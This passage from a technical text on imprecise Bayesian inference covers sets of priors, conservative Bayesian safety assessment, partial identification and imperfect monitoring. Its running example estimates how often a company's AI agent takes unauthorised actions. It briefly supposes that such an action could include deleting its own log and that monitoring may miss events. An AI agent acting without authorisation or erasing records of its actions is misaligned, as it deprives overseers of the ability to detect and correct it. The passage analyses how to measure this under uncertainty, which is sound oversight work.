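In the normal case, the analyst also can't start from near-ignorance with a fixed prior strength. Unlike a proportion, a normal mean has no limits, so a set that allowed every prior mean would still allow every posterior mean after any amount of data. The analyst therefore has to get bounds on the prior mean from someone.

### Updating all at once or in batches

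With a single prior, an analyst can process 20 records together or in two batches of 10 and get the same posterior. The same is true of a set of priors if the analyst updates every member each time. But the updated set is no longer a rectangle in mean and strength. After 6 events in 20, the prior with mean 0.10 and strength 5 becomes a posterior with mean 0.26 and strength 25, and no posterior in the set combines a mean of 0.26 with a strength of 60. An analyst who records only the lowest and highest means and strengths, and treats every combination as possible, adds distributions that could not have come from any of the original priors.

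Suppose the company's 6 events all occur in the first 10 deployments and the next 10 have none. After the first batch, the interval runs from 0.136 to 0.433, with strengths from 15 to 50. If the analyst starts again from the rectangle formed by these two ranges, the second batch gives 0.082 to 0.361, which is nearly twice as wide as the correct interval of 0.113 to 0.260. If the batch without events comes first, the same shortcut gives 0.106 to 0.288, so its result depends on the order of the data.

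Walter's 2010 slides show that the shortcut never gives a narrower interval than the direct method. The two agree if neither batch conflicts with the set in use at the time, or if both conflict in the same direction, so a difference between them means there was a conflict along the way. But an analyst who believes that the order of the records is irrelevant has no reason to report the wider interval. The analyst can avoid it by keeping the original set and the running totals, and updating from the beginning each time.

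### Objections to the rectangle

*On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences* (Walter, Augustin and Coolen, 2011) describes several faults in the rectangular set. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the general version of that set. One fault is that the extra width begins as soon as the observed frequency leaves the experts' range, however small the sample. With 20 deployments, any number of events other than 1 or 2 counts as a conflict. Even zero events counts as one, although an agent with a true rate of 0.02 would produce that result about two times in three.

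A single observation is worse, since its frequency can only be 0 or 1. After one deployment, the company's interval runs from 0.017 to 0.098 if the deployment was clean and from 0.044 to 0.250 if it was not. Both intervals are wider than the original, which had a width of 0.08, though the first is only slightly wider. This isn't dilation, because neither contains the original interval.

Another fault is that the strength determines both how much weight the expert's estimate gets and how much of the disagreement between experts remains after updating. Suppose the most confident engineers were even more confident, so that the highest strength was 200 instead of 40, and the company then saw 1 event in 20, well within the expected range. The interval would be 0.073 wide instead of 0.053, so the report would be less precise even though the experts were more confident and the data supported them.

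A model whose interval widens when data conflict with the experts' priors also makes it harder to guarantee precision in advance. If the company wants an interval no wider than 0.05, a fixed prior strength of 20 guarantees one after 12 deployments. With strengths from 5 to 40, 24 deployments are enough if the observed frequency stays within the experts' range, but guaranteeing that width for every possible record takes 650. This seems to me more reasonable than faulty, since the fixed-strength model can guarantee the width after 12 deployments only by ignoring conflict.

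Walter and colleagues also tried combining two predictions after updating. Suppose an earlier version of the agent had 1 event in 19 deployments (invented), and the new version has 6 in 20. Walley's near-ignorance model with s = 1 gives an event probability of 0.286 to 0.333 from the new records alone and 0.175 to 0.200 from both sets of records together. The combined prediction runs from the lowest of these bounds to the highest, 0.175 to 0.333. This wider interval reflects the conflict between the old and new records, and it always includes the frequency observed in the new ones, here 0.30.

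If the new version had 1 event instead, the new records alone would give an interval of 0.048 to 0.095, which contains the one from the pooled records. The old records would then have no effect on the answer, even though this is the case where they agree best with the new ones. The method's inventors acknowledge that this may be surprising and suggest giving the pooled prediction a minimum weight. With a minimum of one half, the interval narrows to between 0.049 and 0.085.

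### A set that also rewards agreement

Walter and Coolen wanted a set of priors that would widen the interval after a surprise and narrow it by more than usual when the data closely match the experts' expectations. Their solution is easiest to see on a different graph, with the prior strength n0 on the horizontal axis and n0 · (y − 1/2) on the vertical axis. (They shift the horizontal axis by 2, which makes no difference here.) Each observation moves every prior one step to the right, and half a step up if the event occurred or half a step down if it didn't. Because all the priors move the same way, the set keeps its shape.

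On this graph, priors with the same mean lie on a straight line through the origin. Walter and Coolen therefore compare the interval of means to the shadow that the set would cast in the light from a lamp at the origin. The shadow shrinks as the set moves away from the lamp. A long, thin set casts a smaller shadow when it points at the lamp than when it is side-on.

Their set is shaped like a boat, with a pointed bow facing the lamp and a flat stern. At strength n0, it extends a · (1 − e^(−b(n0 − L))) on either side of its centre line, where L is again the lowest strength, a controls the width, and b controls how quickly the boat broadens. Data that match the experts' expectations move the boat straight back along its centre line, while conflicting data move it sideways, so that the lamp shines on its flank. The boat's width levels off at 2a, so its strongest priors all have means close to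 the centre. In a rectangular set, the strongest priors can have any mean in the range, so they preserve much more disagreement.

In one of the paper's examples, the strengths run from 1 to 22 and the prior means from about 0.32 to 0.68, an interval 0.37 wide. If 5 of 10 trials are successes, as the centre of the set predicts, the boat gives an interval 0.11 wide, compared with 0.25 for the rectangle with the same ranges. If all 10 are successes, the widths are 0.33 and 0.44. The boat's interval is therefore three times as wide when the data conflict with the priors as when they agree, while the rectangle's is less than twice as wide.

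Choosing the boat shape is harder. An analyst can ask an engineer for a range of rates and a range of imaginary deployments, but can hardly ask for b. Walter and Coolen suggest choosing the shape by looking at the intervals it would produce for hypothetical data. This is reasonable if the analyst does it before seeing the real data, but the set then describes how the analyst would like to learn at least as much as what the experts believe. Walter admits in his thesis that the case for a narrower range of means at low strengths is as convincing as the case for a narrower range at high strengths.

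### An application to driving scenarios

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) applied the general model to the testing of autonomous vehicles in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*. They wanted to measure how closely a collection of test scenarios matches the conditions a vehicle will meet on the road. They divided driving conditions into 32 categories, using two levels each of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. They generated 1,600 artificial scenarios, deliberately including more difficult conditions, such as bad weather and night driving.

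The real mix of operating conditions is unknown, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimated it with Dirichlet priors whose strength ranged from 5 to 20. They compared this estimate with the test scenarios by total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any group of categories. The distance was between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and they concluded that the scenarios represented the operating conditions very well.

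This result demonstrates the calculation but provides little evidence about real roads. The prior put urban driving at 40 per cent, and deliberate oversampling raised its share of the test scenarios to about 46 per cent. The distance is below half a percentage point, so the estimated road conditions must also have been about 46 per cent urban, and the counts behind that estimate must have had nearly the same bias as the tests. The paper gives no separate counts from real driving. The distance also grows almost exactly in proportion to the prior strength, as it would if only the prior separated the two distributions.

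The interval also leaves out disagreement about the prior means. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set out the theory for a range of means, but in the example they fix all 32 and vary only the prior strength. If two traffic experts disagreed about the share of urban driving, the reported range would not reflect their disagreement.

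## Bounds when experts give only a few points of a prior

The sets of priors in the last two sections consist of beta distributions or their relatives, but experts seldom think in terms of such distributions. The company's lead engineer might say, "I'm 90 per cent sure that p is at most 0.01", and decline to say more. (This judgment and the engineer's later ones are invented.) Statisticians call 0.01 the engineer's 90 per cent quantile. Some beta distributions match this quantile, as do lopsided and two-peaked distributions that have no standard name. An analyst who wants to add nothing to the engineer's judgment must include every matching distribution in the set.

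### Why one point in each interval is enough

The engineer's judgment splits the possible values of p into two intervals. Every prior in the set gives probability 0.9 to the values from 0 to 0.01 and 0.1 to the values above 0.01, but it can distribute the probability within each interval in any way.

Suppose the company wants the posterior probability that p is at most 0.01. By Bayes' rule, this is

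0.9·A/(0.9·A + 0.1·B),

where A is the average likelihood of the records over the lower interval, weighted by the prior, and B is the same average over the upper interval. However a prior spreads its 0.9, A lies between the smallest and largest likelihoods in the interval. A prior that puts the whole 0.9 at one point can already give A any value in that range, so spreading the mass never produces a more extreme answer. For the lower bound, the analyst puts the 0.9 where the records are least likely and the 0.1 where they are most likely. For the upper bound, the analyst does the reverse.

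Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove that one point per interval is also enough for many other questions, such as the expected value of p. Each answer is a ratio of two averages over the prior, E[f]/E[g], where g is the likelihood and f is the likelihood multiplied by the quantity of interest. If a prior gives the answer φ, then f − φg averages to zero over that prior. When f and g are continuous, each interval contains a point where f − φg equals its average over that interval. Moving each interval's mass to its point keeps the overall average at zero, so the answer is still φ.

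### One statement

Every prior in the set assigns probability exactly 0.9 to p being at most 0.01. After the company observes one deployment, these placements of the prior mass give the bounds.

| Deployment | Bound | Position of the 0.9 | Position of the 0.1 | Probability that p ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Lower | 0.01 | Just above 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Clean | Upper | Anywhere up to 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
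| Event | Lower | 0 | Anywhere above 0.01 | 0 |
| Event | Upper | 0.01 | Just above 0.01 | 0.9 |

The exact 0.9 widens to an interval from 0.9 to 1 after a clean deployment, or from 0 to 0.9 after an event. Both outcomes make the answer less precise, so this is a borderline case of dilation.

More clean deployments never raise the lower bound, because the two masses can sit so close together that a clean record is almost equally likely under either. The set as a whole therefore shows inertia, although no single prior in it does. A prior with 0.9 at 0.01 and 0.1 at 0.011 gives the claim a probability of 0.961 after 1,000 clean deployments. If the 0.1 sits at 0.01001 instead, the probability is only 0.901. Under every prior in the set, the probability would approach 1 if the clean record continued for long enough, but for any number of deployments the set contains priors under which it has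 barely risen from 0.9.

The bounds are even less informative if the company sees one event and at least one clean deployment, because the interval then runs from 0 to 1. The event rules out the 0.9 in a prior that puts it at exactly 0, and the clean deployment rules out the 0.1 in a prior that puts it at exactly 1.

### A second statement

Now suppose the engineer adds, "and I'm 50 per cent sure that p is at most 0.0001." Together the two judgments put 0.5 between 0 and 0.0001, 0.4 between 0.0001 and 0.01, and 0.1 above 0.01. After n clean deployments, the least favourable prior has the 0.5 at 0.0001, the 0.4 at 0.01 and the 0.1 just above 0.01, so the lower bound is

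(0.5 · 0.9999^n + 0.4 · 0.99^n)/(0.5 · 0.9999^n + 0.5 · 0.99^n).

At n = 100, the two powers are 0.990 and 0.366, and the bound is about 0.946. At n = 500, they are 0.951 and 0.0066, and the bound is 0.9986.

The probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 are still placed next to each other, so no clean record can change their ratio. But the second judgment keeps half the probability a hundred times lower, where a long clean record is much more likely, so this half gradually comes to make up most of the posterior.

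The second judgment might not have helped as much if the engineer had instead added, "and I'm 95 per cent sure that p is at most 0.05."

| Statements | 20 clean | 100 clean | 500 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure p ≤ 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Also 50% sure p ≤ 0.0001 | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.9986 |
| Also 95% sure p ≤ 0.05 | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.947 |

The two additions are about equally useful after 100 clean deployments, but after that the judgment about 0.05 adds nothing. It places half of the engineer's doubt above 0.05, where clean deployments soon count heavily against it, but the other half can stay just above 0.01 indefinitely. If a long clean record is likely, an analyst who can ask only one more question should ask about values well below the claim.

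The judgment about 0.0001 does less to keep the lower bound high once an event occurs. After 1 event in 20 deployments, the bound is only 0.02. With further clean deployments it rises to 0.8 by about the 464th and stays there. The prior probability of 0.5 may sit at exactly p = 0, where the event eliminates it and leaves 0.4 against 0.1. If the engineer also rules out any p below 0.00001, the event can no longer eliminate the 0.5, and the lower bound after 1 event in 1,000 deployments rises from 0.80 to 0.99.

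### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have built a method called conservative Bayesian inference on sets like these. An assessor states only what the evidence supports about the probability of failure, then reports the least favourable posterior that any prior consistent with those statements can give.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, explain why catastrophic failures call for this treatment. A beta prior does little harm when failures are plentiful. But engineers usually redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the earlier data obsolete, so the assessor only has records without catastrophic failures. For an underwater robot that turns valves, Zhao and colleagues estimated the probabilities of ordinary transitions with Walter and Augustin's sets of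 priors and those of catastrophic ones with conservative Bayesian inference. In their simulation, the true probability of catastrophic failure from an unsafe state was 0.00001. Starting from 90 per cent confidence that such a failure was impossible, they obtained a worst-case expected probability of 0.000032 after 49 missions.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to autonomous vehicles. The RAND Corporation had calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues supposed that the developers were aiming for a rate 100 times lower and that the assessor was 90 per cent sure they had achieved it. Under those assumptions, 69 million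 miles were enough. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, the fleet would need 476 million.

The reduction in required miles comes almost entirely from the prior judgment. Because the developers' target is so much stricter than the claim, the assessor is at least 90 per cent confident in the claim before any miles are driven, and the 69 million miles only raise that confidence to 95 per cent. (RAND's "confidence" is also frequentist, so the two mileages don't measure quite the same thing.) The method is conservative about the parts of the prior the assessor doesn't specify, but it treats the stated 90 per cent as exact.

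The assessor therefore needs good grounds for the chosen figure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) suggest independent tests, robustness analyses, development records and experience with comparable systems. They accept that this evidence may not point to a single correct figure, and recommend repeating the calculation with any other defensible figures.

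The stated quantile also limits which claims testing can support. Zhao and colleagues show that no amount of driving will support a claim that the fatality rate is below the one in the prior judgment. The same limit applies to the company's engineer, who gave only the 90 per cent quantile at 0.01. The lower bound on the probability that p is at most 0.001 stays at 0 however much testing is done, because the whole 0.9 may lie between 0.001 and 0.01. For the weaker claim that p is at most 0.02, the lower bound starts at 0.9 and rises to 0.917 after 20 clean deployments and 0.95 after 74.

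*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar ceiling on worst-case confidence when a vehicle moves to a new operating area. The prior statements set this ceiling, however much testing the vehicle did before the move. In an example with 200 clean scenarios in the new area, raising the number of clean scenarios in the old area from 0 to 1,000 lifts worst-case confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899.

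### The chance of a clean future

A manager may care less about p than about whether the next batch of deployments will be clean. If all k deployments so far have been clean, the probability under each prior that the next m will also be clean is E[(1 − p)^(k+m)]/E[(1 − p)^k]. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper gives a general solution for φ, the lowest value of this probability across all priors in the set, for any number of stated intervals.

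The most damaging prior has to compromise. Large values of p make a future event more likely, but the clean record has already discredited them. Salako and Muhammad show that the compromise occurs at a critical value y\*, which satisfies

φ = (1 − y\*)^m · (m + k)/k.

The mass in each interval sits at the point closest to y\*, which is the upper end of an interval below y\*, the lower end of an interval above y\*, and y\* itself in the interval that contains it. Since φ and y\* depend on each other, a computer finds them together by repeated approximation.

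Given the engineer's single statement and 20 clean deployments, the least favourable prior for the next 100 puts probability 0.9 on a failure rate of 0.01 and probability 0.1 on a rate of about 0.028. The lower probability that all 100 will be clean is 0.344, up from 0.329 before any data. More clean deployments can never raise it above 0.99^100, or 0.366, because the prior may still put the 0.9 at 0.01. Adding the statement about 0.0001 raises this ceiling to 0.990.

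When there have been failures, a second critical value appears below y\*, and mass moves away from it. In intervals below this value, the mass goes to the lower end, where the observed failures count most heavily against it. If the assessor has stated only two intervals, then after one failure the mass in the lower interval goes to p = 0, which the failure rules out, and the rest goes almost to p = 1. The lower bound therefore falls to 0, and no number of later successes can raise it.

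Salako and Muhammad think it misguided to call this result too conservative, because the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's stated beliefs and the observations allow. This is logically correct, but an engineer who gave a single quantile would almost certainly reject a prior split between 0 and nearly 1 if shown one. A bound of 0 is therefore a reason to ask the engineer more questions rather than to condemn the agent. According to Salako and Muhammad, the assessor needs at least three intervals, with evidence that the failure probability is very small but not zero.

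Salako and Muhammad also measured how much the shape of a prior can contribute unnoticed. An assessor wants 99 per cent confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a flat prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. They then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three intervals, divided at 0.000001 and 0.0001, and allowed any shape within them. The requirement rose to 46,861. With one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. These totals are only illustrative, because nobody would choose a flat prior for software they expected to be safe. But they show that assuming the prior was flat within each interval had replaced about nine-tenths of the larger testing requirement with no failures, and about four-fifths with one.

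Long-term predictions are easier if the assessor gives some probability to p being exactly 0, because that probability is a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for any length of time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to aircraft. Flight tests can't support a prediction for the entire life of an aircraft type, but they may support one for the first six months of a small fleet. Six months without failure then help to support a prediction for the next six months of a larger fleet.

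### No prior is worst for every question

The least favourable prior depends on the question, so a prior that gives the worst case for one question may not give it for another. Suppose the company's analyst first asks for the highest expected value of p after 20 clean deployments, given the engineer's single statement. The answer is 0.0119, and the prior that produces it puts probability 0.9 on p = 0.01 and 0.1 on p = 0.059. The analyst keeps this prior as a standard pessimistic case.

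Suppose the company will release the agent only if it is 95 per cent confident that p is at most 0.02. The saved prior gives 96.1 per cent, so the agent passes, but it should fail because the true lower bound is 91.7 per cent. All values above 0.02 count equally against the claim, so confidence is lowest when the 0.1 of prior probability is just above 0.02, where a clean record reduces its weight least. The saved prior put it at 0.059, where 20 clean deployments removed much of its weight.

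Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the same mistake with the vehicle figures. They used the worst prior for the expected fatality rate to calculate confidence in a bound, then used the worst prior for that confidence to calculate the expected rate. Both results were too optimistic, except at the one mileage where the two priors coincided. The mistake can never make a result too pessimistic, because no prior in the set gives a worse answer than the worst-case prior for that quantity.

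A less informative failure log can similarly leave an assessor more confident. In Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study of vehicle data, a safety monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The assessor sets a tiny minimum on the total failure probability, but not on the probability of each type of failure. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor's confidence falls, then recovers after enough operation without failures. If the log records a false alarm, confidence falls to 0 and stays there. This is because a prior can assign the whole minimum to missed dangers and treat false alarms as impossible whenever the monitor is good, so a single false alarm rules out that the monitor is good. Setting a minimum for each type of failure allows confidence to recover in both cases.

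These calculations treat trials as independent, an assumption that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reconsiders.

### One end of the interval or the gap

Conservative Bayesian inference uses the same sets of priors and much of the same mathematics as robust Bayesian analysis. A robust analyst looks at the gap between the two bounds, while a conservative assessor reports only the unfavourable bound and checks whether it is good enough. Salako and Muhammad describe this check as a special case of worst-case choice between accepting and rejecting a system.

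An interval's lower end and its width can rank two systems differently. If the company requires 95 per cent confidence, an interval from 0.96 to 1 passes and one from 0.93 to 0.94 fails, although the second is much less sensitive to the prior. Reporting only the lower end suits a regulator with a fixed threshold, but it doesn't show whether a failing system would have passed under most of the priors or under none of them. The company needs to know this when it decides whether to collect more data or redesign the agent.

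When the gap is reported, it is often very large for sets defined by a few quantiles. After 6 events in 20 deployments, the engineers' beta priors with strengths from 5 to 40 put the probability of an event in the next deployment between 0.113 and 0.260. Under the lead engineer's single quantile, the range is 0 to 1. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) describes this contrast in general terms. Families with a few adjustable parameters can make an answer look robust, but only through strong assumptions about the prior's shape, especially in its tails, that limited information rarely justifies. Sets that fix only a few facts about the prior can make the same answer extremely unstable.

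An analyst can work between these extremes by collecting more quantiles. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints*, prove that as the stated intervals become finer, the lower and upper bounds both approach the answer from a single, fully specified prior. They also stress that the whole set represents the assessor's beliefs, and that the extreme prior may change as data arrive. Showing that prior to the expert can still be useful. If the engineer objects that p can't plausibly be either 0.01 or very slightly above it, the analyst can ask why and use the answer to constrain the set further, preferably before seeing the records. Contamination and density-ratio sets, covered in the section on dilation, limit the prior's shape in other ways.

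## When the chance of detecting or reporting an event is unknown

So far, every deployment without a report has counted as clean. But the company's monitoring may miss some unauthorised actions, and perhaps nobody knows how many. Let the detection probability d be the chance that monitoring notices and reports an unauthorised action. If there are no false reports, a deployment produces a report with probability p·d. Counting reports therefore can't distinguish p = 0.05 and d = 1 from p = 0.20 and d = 0.25, because both give a report probability of 0.05.

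### A set of likelihoods

Suppose the engineers agree only that d lies between 0.25 and 1 (an invented range, like the other figures for the company in this section). For a given d, the likelihood of k reports in n deployments is proportional to

(p·d)^k · (1 − p·d)^(n − k).

Each value of d gives a different likelihood, so the analyst has a set of likelihoods as well as a set of priors. The analyst applies Bayes' rule to every pair of prior and likelihood and keeps all the resulting posteriors. When d is below 1, the posterior is no longer a beta distribution, so computing its mean takes some numerical work.

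The table uses the company's first set of priors, with means from 0.01 to 0.10 and a strength of 20, and assumes that 5 per cent of deployments produce a report.

| Deployments | d = 1 | d = 0.25 | d from 0.25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.030 to 0.075 | 0.047 to 0.119 | 0.030 to 0.119 |
| 200 | 0.046 to 0.055 | 0.142 to 0.170 | 0.046 to 0.170 |
| 2,000 | 0.0496 to 0.0505 | 0.192 to 0.196 | 0.050 to 0.196 |
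| Unlimited | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.20 |

If the company knew d, disagreement between the priors would soon stop mattering. After 2,000 deployments, that disagreement accounts for a width of 0.001 if d = 1, and 0.004 if d = 0.25. The rest of the width in the last column comes from not knowing d, and watching more deployments doesn't reduce it. The interval widens from 0.089 to 0.15 because the priors all have means of 0.10 or less, which at first keeps the upper end low.

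To narrow the interval further, the company has to study its monitoring. It could stage 100 unauthorised actions and count how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 50, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for d is about 0.40 to 0.60. A long-run report rate of 0.05 then puts p between 0.083 and 0.125. This depends on the staged actions being as easy to notice as real ones, which is hard to check. People dispute the meaning of some real AI measurements for similar reasons.

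Economists say that p is partially identified here, because even unlimited data of the same kind would only narrow it to a range. Charles Manski developed much of the theory, including in his 2003 book *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. He starts with the bounds that follow from the data and the weakest assumptions, then shows how much each further assumption narrows them. If the company assumes nothing about d, a report rate of 0.05 puts p between 0.05 and 1. Assuming that d is at least 0.25 lowers the upper bound to 0.20.

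### One prior on the detection probability

A Bayesian with a single prior can avoid the interval by putting a distribution on d as well. With unlimited data, this analyst learns that p·d = 0.05 and nothing else. If g is the prior density of d and h is the prior density of p, the posterior density of d is proportional to

g(d) · h(0.05/d)/d,

where the division by d comes from changing variables from p to the report rate. The data have fixed the product, but the priors still determine how probable each combination of p and d is.

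With a flat prior on p and a flat prior on d between 0.25 and 1, the posterior mean of p is 0.108. If the density of d instead rises linearly from zero at 0.25, the mean is 0.079, and if it falls linearly to zero at 1, the mean is 0.127. Keeping the flat prior on d but replacing the flat prior on p with the company's prior, which has mean 0.05 and strength 20, lowers the mean from 0.108 to 0.081. More deployments would not shrink any of these differences.

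An analyst who uses a single prior can still report uncertainty honestly. With the two flat priors, the 95 per cent credible interval for p runs from 0.052 to 0.193, which is nearly the whole identified range, and more data would not narrow it. Reporting only "0.108, based on two million deployments" would hide this uncertainty from the reader.

### What no reports can mean

If the company knows that d is at least 0.25, a long record without reports is still evidence that events are rare. After 20 such deployments, the first set of priors gives an interval of 0.005 to 0.082, compared with 0.005 to 0.05 under perfect monitoring. After 2,000, the upper end is about 0.004 instead of 0.001. If monitoring catches only a quarter of events, the company needs roughly four times as many deployments to bring the upper end equally low.

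If d may be 0, the upper end of the interval never falls. When d = 0, no event is ever reported, so the likelihood of no reports is 1 for every p and each posterior equals its prior. After 2,000 deployments without a report, the interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.10.

With a single prior that allows very small values of d, deployments without a report still lower the estimate of p, but very slowly. If the priors on p and d are both flat from 0 to 1, the posterior mean of p is 0.26 after 20 deployments without a report, 0.12 after 2,000 and 0.07 after a million. With perfect monitoring and the same flat prior on p, it would be about one in a million after a million deployments. The likelihood depends on p and d only through their product, so a record without reports is equally good evidence that the agent is safe and that the monitoring doesn't work.

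### False reports

Suppose monitoring also reports an unauthorised action in a fraction f of clean deployments. The report rate r is then p·d + (1 − p)·f, and solving for p gives

p = (r − f)/(d − f).

With r = 0.05, d between 0.25 and 1, and f between 0 and 0.02, p lies between 0.031 and 0.20. When unauthorised actions are rare, a false-report rate of 2 per cent can account for nearly two-fifths of the reports. If f could be as high as 0.05, every report might be false and the lower bound would be 0. Missed events therefore raise the upper bound, and false reports reduce the lower one. The company can reduce the uncertainty about false reports by investigating each report, but it can't investigate events that nobody reported.

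### Near-ignorance and imperfect observation

Imperfect monitoring is a much bigger problem for near-ignorance sets, whose interval for the next outcome starts at 0 to 1, even if the analyst knows d exactly. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proves a general theorem about continuous quantities that depend on p. If the upper expectation of such a quantity before any data is the largest value the quantity can take, and the likelihood of the records is positive and continuous where the quantity reaches that value, then updating leaves the upper expectation unchanged. The same holds for the lower expectation and the smallest value.

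The probability of an unauthorised action in the next deployment is p, which can be as high as 1. Under perfect monitoring, one deployment without a report has zero likelihood at p = 1, which allows the upper bound in Walley's model to fall. But if monitoring misses 1 per cent of events, 20 deployments without a report have a likelihood of 0.01^20, or 10^−40, at p = 1. A near-ignorance set contains priors that put all but 10^−50 of their probability extremely close to p = 1. After the update, such a prior still gives an unauthorised action a probability of practically 1.

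If events can be missed, the upper bound stays at 1 whether or not false reports are possible. If there are no false reports, the first report raises the lower bound above 0 because it must come from a real event. If false reports are also possible, the lower bound stays at 0, which gives the permanently vacuous interval mentioned earlier.

In Walley's model, any observation error, however small, raises the upper bound to 1. With s = 2 and 20 deployments without a report, the upper bound is 0.091 if d is exactly 1, but 1 if d is 0.9999. With a single flat prior, the posterior mean rises only from 0.045 to 0.046 even when d falls to 0.99. Piatti and colleagues conclude that an analyst should judge the size of an observation error relative to how weak the prior beliefs are, and that an error too small to matter for one prior may matter a great deal for a set of priors.

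This differs from the problem of an unknown d. The set shows inertia, as it did with the lead engineer's single quantile, although the posterior from each prior in it would eventually converge to the true p.

Piatti and colleagues considered some ways around the theorem. An analyst could put a near-ignorance set of priors on the report rate instead of on p, but a correct set has to respect the limits that errors place on that rate, and the analyst then can't learn from the data either. An analyst who ignores those limits and converts the answer back to p may get a probability outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, with d = 0.25 and f = 0.02, a report rate of 0 converts to p = −0.087. Most people who use Walley's model assume perfect observation. Piatti and colleagues consider this assumption hard to justify but acknowledge that it has given useful results in practice.

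They suggest excluding priors that come too close to certainty. Preliminary experiments indicated that this allows learning, but they had no principle for choosing the cutoff. The company's expert priors avoid the problem because none comes close to making it certain that every deployment will go wrong. The theorem seems a good reason to get at least a rough upper limit on the prior mean from someone who knows the system.

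### Missing records

Sometimes the company knows that it failed to observe a deployment, because the log is missing. Leaving that deployment out, as most analysts would, can be a mistake. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, by de Cooman and Zaffalon, shows why with a medical example. A patient has a disease with probability 0.01 and takes a perfect test for it, but the result is missing. Ignoring the test leaves the probability at 0.01, which is correct if results are missing at random, meaning that positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing. But if only positive results go missing, the patient certainly has the disease, and if only negative ones do, the patient certainly doesn't. A doctor who knows nothing about why results go missing can conclude only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

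The conservative updating rule of de Cooman and Zaffalon fills in the missing values in every possible way, updates on each completed record and reports the lowest and highest answers. Suppose the company has 18 clean logs and 2 missing ones, and its monitoring is otherwise perfect. With the first set of priors, leaving out the missing logs gives an interval of 0.005 to 0.053. Allowing for 0, 1 or 2 events in them raises the upper end to 0.10. This caution is sensible if an unauthorised action might include deleting the log. If a tenth of all logs keep going missing, the interval will always be at least about 0.10 wide, however many deployments the company runs.

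The rule is too cautious when the analyst knows why some data are missing. Zaffalon and Miranda (2014), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, therefore treat some gaps as random and fill in only the others in every possible way. They prove that this conservative inference rule is coherent in Walley's sense.

In one example, a patient has shortness of breath and no sign of bronchitis. A junior doctor ordered no tests and recorded only that the patient either smokes or has recently visited Asia, but not both. The test results are missing at random, because the doctor would have skipped the tests whatever they might have shown. The vagueness about smoking and travel may not be random, since the patient might be hiding something. In the example's artificial model of the diseases, a smoker who hasn't visited Asia has a probability of 0.423 of lung cancer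 and 0.042 of tuberculosis. For a non-smoker who has, the probabilities are 0.052 and 0.258. The conservative inference rule keeps both pairs, so it can't choose between the diagnoses. A senior doctor who uses the rule therefore asks the patient which description is true.

If the senior doctor had treated the vague answer as random too, the probability of cancer would have been 0.418, almost the same as for the smoker, because smoking is far more common than visiting Asia in the model. An abnormal X-ray would have raised it to 0.859. But the patient was the traveller, for whom the same X-ray result gives a probability of 0.754 for tuberculosis and 0.151 for cancer. The interval was useful because it showed the doctor which question to ask.

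### Dependence between deployments

All these calculations assume that deployments are independent. They may not be, if the agent handles similar tasks in a row or if one mistake corrupts a file that later deployments use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, represent this with a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It adds one parameter, λ, which is the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ = p, trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster and so do successes, and if it is smaller, they tend to alternate. The probability of n clean deployments is

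(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − λ)·p/(1 − p)]^(n − 1).

With p = 0.05, the probability of 20 clean deployments is 0.36 if they are independent, 0.57 if λ = 0.5, and 0.95 if λ = 1. When λ = 1, either every deployment includes an unauthorised action or none does, so 20 clean deployments provide no more evidence than one.

Even a small doubt about independence can matter. The lead engineer from the earlier example was 90 per cent sure that p is at most 0.01 and 50 per cent sure that it is at most 0.0001. If the engineer also gives a probability of 0.05 to positive dependence, the least favourable prior puts that 0.05 on perfect clustering, with p just above 0.01.

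| Clean deployments | Lowest confidence that p ≤ 0.01, if independent | With 5 per cent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| 100 | 0.946 | 0.904 |
| 300 | 0.990 | 0.907 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.901 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.788 |

The confidence rises slightly and then falls, even though every deployment is clean. An agent with p = 0.0001 and independent deployments has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 clean deployments. A perfectly clustered agent with p = 0.01 has a 99 per cent chance, so a very long clean record is eventually evidence for the clustered agent over the independent one.

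Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall for three assessors who each had a fully specified prior for p, a 5 per cent doubt about positive dependence and a 5 per cent doubt about negative dependence. They proved that confidence always falls towards zero in such cases if the assessor gives positive dependence any probability above zero. Doubts about negative dependence had no visible effect, because a system whose successes and failures tend to alternate is unlikely to produce a long run of successes.

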